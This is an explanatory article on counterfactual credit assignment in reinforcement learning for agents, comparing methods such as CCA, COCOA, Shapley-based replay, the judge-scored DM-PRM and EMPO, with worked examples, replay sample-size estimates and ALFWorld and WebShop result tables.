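In the example with two calls, call B has the higher action value, 75% against 25%, although call A appears in more of the successful runs. But action values don't show what would have happened in one particular run if the agent had acted differently.

Suppose A succeeds only on occasions when B would have succeeded too. Replacing A with B would then never have turned a success into a failure. If A instead succeeds exactly when B would fail, the replacement would have turned all of A's successes into failures. Both cases are consistent with the same success rates, with B succeeding 50 percentage points more often on average. That average difference is enough to train an agent that can't tell the occasions apart, but explaining a single run also requires knowing the chance events in that run.

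The credit an action receives also depends on the action that replaces it. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) calculated credit for a 13-step solution to a small puzzle in which the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. When they used random actions as replacements, credit was spread almost evenly, since every step was necessary. When they used the actions of a navigator that heads for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit, because the navigator would have taken them anyway.

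### Separating skill from luck

Mesnard and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA), estimates such effects during training without rerunning anything. They explain it with an example in which Alice plays soccer badly with strangers but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and Alice expected an even game, ordinary training credits all her actions with 1 − 0 = +1. But Megan's skill becomes clear during the game, and Alice's play didn't cause it. With Megan on the team, the expected result was already close to 1, so Alice's actions should get almost no credit.

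CCA therefore calculates

credit = G − V(s, Φ)

G is the return that followed the action, and Φ is information extracted from the rest of the run. V(s, Φ) is the expected return from situation s given Φ. If Φ is independent of the action taken in s, training still moves the policy in the right direction on average, and the credit varies no more than it would without Φ.

The calculation would fail if Φ revealed which call the agent made. The expected return after call B would then be 0.75, so B's average credit would be 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. Call A's would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The agent would learn nothing, because the method would attribute every difference between the calls to luck. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness.

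Counterfactual credit assignment (CCA) trains one network to extract information that predicts the return and another to guess the action from that information. To keep the information from revealing the action, CCA penalizes the first network whenever its output helps the second. In a test task, the agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and should choose the same number. Random noise disturbs the reward, and the agent then receives feedback that mixes the number, its choice and the noise. Strong noise badly hurt ordinary policy gradient but hardly affected CCA. With very little noise, CCA did somewhat worse than usual because some information about the action still leaked through. Weakening the penalty hurt CCA's performance much more.

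A harder test had three rooms. The agent could pick up a key in the first, collect ten apples in the second, and earn 1 point in the third by opening a door with the key. In one version, the apples in a run were randomly worth either 1 or 10 points each, so they brought 10 or 100 points in total, far more than the door. CCA learned to take the key much sooner than an ordinary actor-critic method, which needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. CCA also beat both versions of hindsight credit assignment. When apples were always worth 1 point, CCA and the ordinary method both solved the task perfectly, while the two hindsight versions struggled.

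### COCOA and the rewarding outcome

Meulemans and colleagues, who introduced COCOA in *Would I Have Gotten That Reward?* (2023), object that the later situation used by the original hindsight method can be detailed enough to reveal the action, even when the action did not affect the reward. The hindsight probability is then 1 for the action taken and 0 for all others. The estimate for call B again uses only B's own runs, so it loses the advantage of sharing data between actions.

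This is normal for language-model agents because the history contains the text of every earlier call. A hindsight method can avoid the problem only by omitting part of the history, as GraphHCA does when it merges states.

COCOA conditions on the reward instead, or on a learned description of what produced it. As Li and colleagues summarize it, the credit for an action is

P(reward | s, a) / P(reward | s) − 1

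Picking up the key raises the chance of the door reward but not of the apple rewards. If the description distinguishes doors from apples, picking up the key gets credit for the door reward and none for the apple rewards, however much the apples are worth.

With a single terminal reward of 1 or 0, however, the formula is the hindsight ratio for success minus 1, so it provides no information beyond accurate forward values. COCOA is more useful when a run contains several rewards with different causes.

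### The skill-and-luck experiment

Li and colleagues built a task in which some successes depend on the agent and others don't. The agent chooses between two actions at each of 100 steps, and the first action selects a branch. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the agent gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip at the second step decides whether the agent gets a similar reward. No other actions affect the reward. The best policy takes the skill branch and then the right last action, which yields about twice the average reward of the luck branch.

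State-based hindsight credit fails here because both branches end with the same observation. Knowing the final state doesn't make either first action more likely, so the hindsight ratio is 1. Conditioning on success doesn't help at first either, because an untrained agent wins half the time on both branches. The first action's true advantage is zero until the agent has learned the last action.

Li and colleagues' method reruns each episode in a simulator with some of the actions redrawn from the agent's policy. Changing only one action at a time would count some effects twice. If the agent must pick up a key and open a door to earn a reward, removing either action loses the whole reward, so their credits add up to twice the reward. To avoid this, the method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an action's effect over all the ways of keeping or redrawing the other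 actions.

Suppose an untrained agent wins on the skill branch, with no noise or discounting. Redrawing the first action lowers its expected reward from 1 to 0.75, redrawing the last lowers it to 0.50, and redrawing both also lowers it to 0.50. The first action's effect is therefore 0.25 if the last action is kept and 0 if it is redrawn, and its credit is the average, 0.125. The last action's effect is 0.50 if the first action is kept and 0.25 if it is redrawn, so its credit is 0.375. The two credits add up to 0.50, the amount by which the run's reward exceeded the agent's average.

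On the luck branch, the last action correctly gets exactly 0 credit. The first action gets +0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss, so choosing this branch gets no credit on average. But the first action still gets more credit for a single lucky win than it did for the skillful win. Even an exact counterfactual for one run includes some luck if the action exposed the agent to it.

The experiment then added random noise to the rewards and trained agents with ten other methods, 50 times at each noise level. Without noise, several of them matched or beat the Shapley method, whose estimates were rough because it used only one rerun per episode. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, the Shapley method did better than all the others, and two standard methods, REINFORCE and PPO, failed. If the noise affects all 100 steps, the total reward varies by about 29 points, while choosing the right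 branch is worth half a point.

The advantage comes from reusing the original noise. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a reward of 100 points for a coin flip plus 1 point for the right action. Rerunning with the same coin result gives the action's effect, 1 point, exactly. With a new flip for each run, reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take about 20,000 pairs of runs. In the skill-and-luck task, the method reuses noise only while the rerun stays in the same situations as the original, so changing the last action keeps nearly all the noise fixed, while changing the branch introduces new noise.

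The reruns double the number of simulated steps per episode. In this task, the method needed so many fewer episodes that it still used fewer simulated steps in total. In another task, 5 to 25 correct actions in a row earned the full reward, and any other action ended the run with a smaller one. There the method used 16 reruns per episode and needed fewer episodes than the other methods, but more simulation in total. All of these tasks are tiny compared with those of a language-model agent, and all have a simulator that can return to any state.

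### Replaying a language agent's run

The direct way to test how much credit a language agent's action deserves is to restore the situation before it, execute the original action and an alternative, and let the same agent finish both attempts. A tree search makes the same comparison when it tries two actions from one node and plays both branches to the end. Zhang proves that the average difference in outcome is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect if both branches start from the same state and use the same agent, time limit and scoring. The estimate applies only to that replacement action and that agent.

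Feeding the old text back to the model restores what it had read, but not its exact internal state. Websites and databases have to be restored separately. Zhang recommends stating what a replay restores and repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much they differ when the action stays the same. If the original action succeeds in 6 of 10 replays one day and 3 of 10 the next, a similar gap between two actions is weak evidence that one is better.

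Logs alone may not show whether an action helps or hurts. Zhang constructs a case in which every recorded run succeeds and the choice of action depends on something the log leaves out. The log is consistent with the first action raising the success rate by 50 percentage points, and also with the action lowering it by 50. The washed plate in the earlier example was this kind of omission. If an agent's choices depend only on recorded text and random sampling, it is fair to compare many runs with the same full text, but such runs are rare.

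Asking a model what the alternative would have led to takes less work than executing it, but brings back the simulator error that execution removes. This error doesn't cancel when an imagined outcome is compared with a real one. Suppose the original and the alternative both succeed half the time, but the model always overestimates the alternative's success rate by 20 percentage points. The original action then gets an average credit of −0.20 instead of 0, and more runs won't correct it.

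### How many replays are enough

Real replays remove the simulator's error but not the effect of chance. Suppose an alternative succeeds 60% of the time and the original action 50%, and each is replayed once. The alternative does better 30% of the time and worse 20% of the time, and the two tie the other 50%. When they don't tie, the original action therefore looks better 40% of the time, even though it is the worse choice.

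A standard formula gives the number of independent replays per action needed to detect a true difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

n = 7.85 · [ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two success rates.

| Success rates | Replays of each action |
|---|---|
| 25% and 75% | 12 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |

The original action needs replays too, because its recorded outcome is only one sample. Testing every action in a 64-turn software run for a 10-point effect would take 385 continuations each for the original action and its replacement at every turn, or about 49,000 in total. If each continuation uses half of a full run's 131,000 tokens, the total is about 3.2 billion tokens.

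Keeping the chance events the same would reduce the number of replays needed. If the alternative action turned 10% of the replays from failure to success and none from success to failure, 71 matched pairs would be enough instead of 385. But replays of a language agent seldom match this closely. Once the alternative returns a different page, the model writes different text and makes different calls, even with the same random seed.

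Establishing that a particular call caused a particular failure requires many replays, unless the call was decisive. Training can work with far fewer, because errors in individual credit estimates average out over many updates. Li and colleagues' method used one replay per episode.

### Asking a model whether each step made progress

Asking a judge takes far less time and money than replaying. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Jev 1.13 as the judge. This commercial model answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. After each run, it reads the log, including whether the run succeeded, and estimates the probability that each step made progress. The paper's method, DM-PRM, subtracts the task's average score from each step's score, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the result to the credit from GRPO or another method.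 Scoring takes less than 2% of the training time and costs under $20 per ALFWorld training run.

These are the success rates of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent:

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
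| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The gains over GRPO are much too large to be due to chance. The gains over GiGPO and GraphGPO on WebShop are smaller than the spread between repetitions, and GraphGPO's ALFWorld result comes from one run. Most WebShop test goals also occurred in training. On goals that did not occur in training, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one training run per method.

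This is good evidence that the scores help train agents, but it doesn't support the title. Fan and colleagues never replaced a step and reran the task, so they didn't test whether high-scoring steps had caused success. The scores distinguish sensible steps from useless ones. Taking an object named in the task scored 0.92 on average, and taking another object scored 0.07. The scores also don't simply repeat the outcome. In ALFWorld, the outcome explained 7% of the variation in scores, and the kind of step explained 39%.

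Some of this knowledge comes from the question itself. For ALFWorld, the question includes instructions to count visits to unsearched places as progress and pointless returns as no progress. The trained agents explored more and returned less, which is useful in that environment but also matches those instructions. As a control, Fan and colleagues gave credit to every step that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. After 60 rounds, an agent trained this way succeeded in 11% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 72% for DM-PRM, because it learned to look around without doing anything. A fairer control would also have included the question's other instructions in the rule.

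DM-PRM's comparison between steps had a weakness in WebShop. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average, while searches scored 0.46. The low scores may have been correct for those purchases, but DM-PRM compared them with the scores of searches made in other situations. In a pilot, the agent bought something in only 23 of 128 runs after three rounds, down from 39, although no agent can succeed in WebShop without buying. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases with purchases and searches with searches, leaving the final reward to guide the choice between buying and searching. A counterfactual test would compare buying with searching from the same page.

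ALFWorld and WebShop are simulators that can be restarted, so a direct test is feasible. Researchers could replace high-scoring and low-scoring steps in the same runs and measure how much the success rate changes.

### When different words produce the same action

Replacing an action also requires deciding when two actions are different. A language agent usually writes reasoning before its command, and many different texts can end in the same command. Ma, Wang and colleagues point out in *One Act, Many Masks* (2026) that training normally treats each text separately. If two responses both open the fridge but receive credits of +1 and −0.5, training makes the first wording more likely and the second less likely.

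If the two responses came from the same situation, and later prompts include only the command, as in the ALFWorld and WebShop experiments, both responses have the same action value, so the difference in credit must be luck. Ma and colleagues' method, EMPO, groups responses with matching contexts and commands and shares the update among them. In the fridge example, both wordings become more likely, roughly as if each had a credit of +0.25.

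With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, EMPO raised GRPO's success rate from 69.5% to 83.3% in ALFWorld and from 62.8% to 70.3% in WebShop. Adding EMPO to GiGPO raised the rates by 3.9 and 3.5 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rates rose by 1.0 to 8.3 points in all four comparisons. Several of the smaller gains are within the spread of three repetitions.

The results support the claim that EMPO improves training, but the reason is less clear. EMPO also averages each response's change in probability over its length. GRPO with only this length averaging, and no sharing, reached 79.7% in ALFWorld, which is most of the gain. In WebShop it reached only 55.5%, so sharing mattered much more there. Simply averaging the credits within each group came within 3 points of EMPO in three of four comparisons and fell 6 points short in the fourth.

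EMPO uses the credits from GRPO or GiGPO without checking them. If every response that opens the fridge gets too much credit, sharing the update makes all of those responses more likely.
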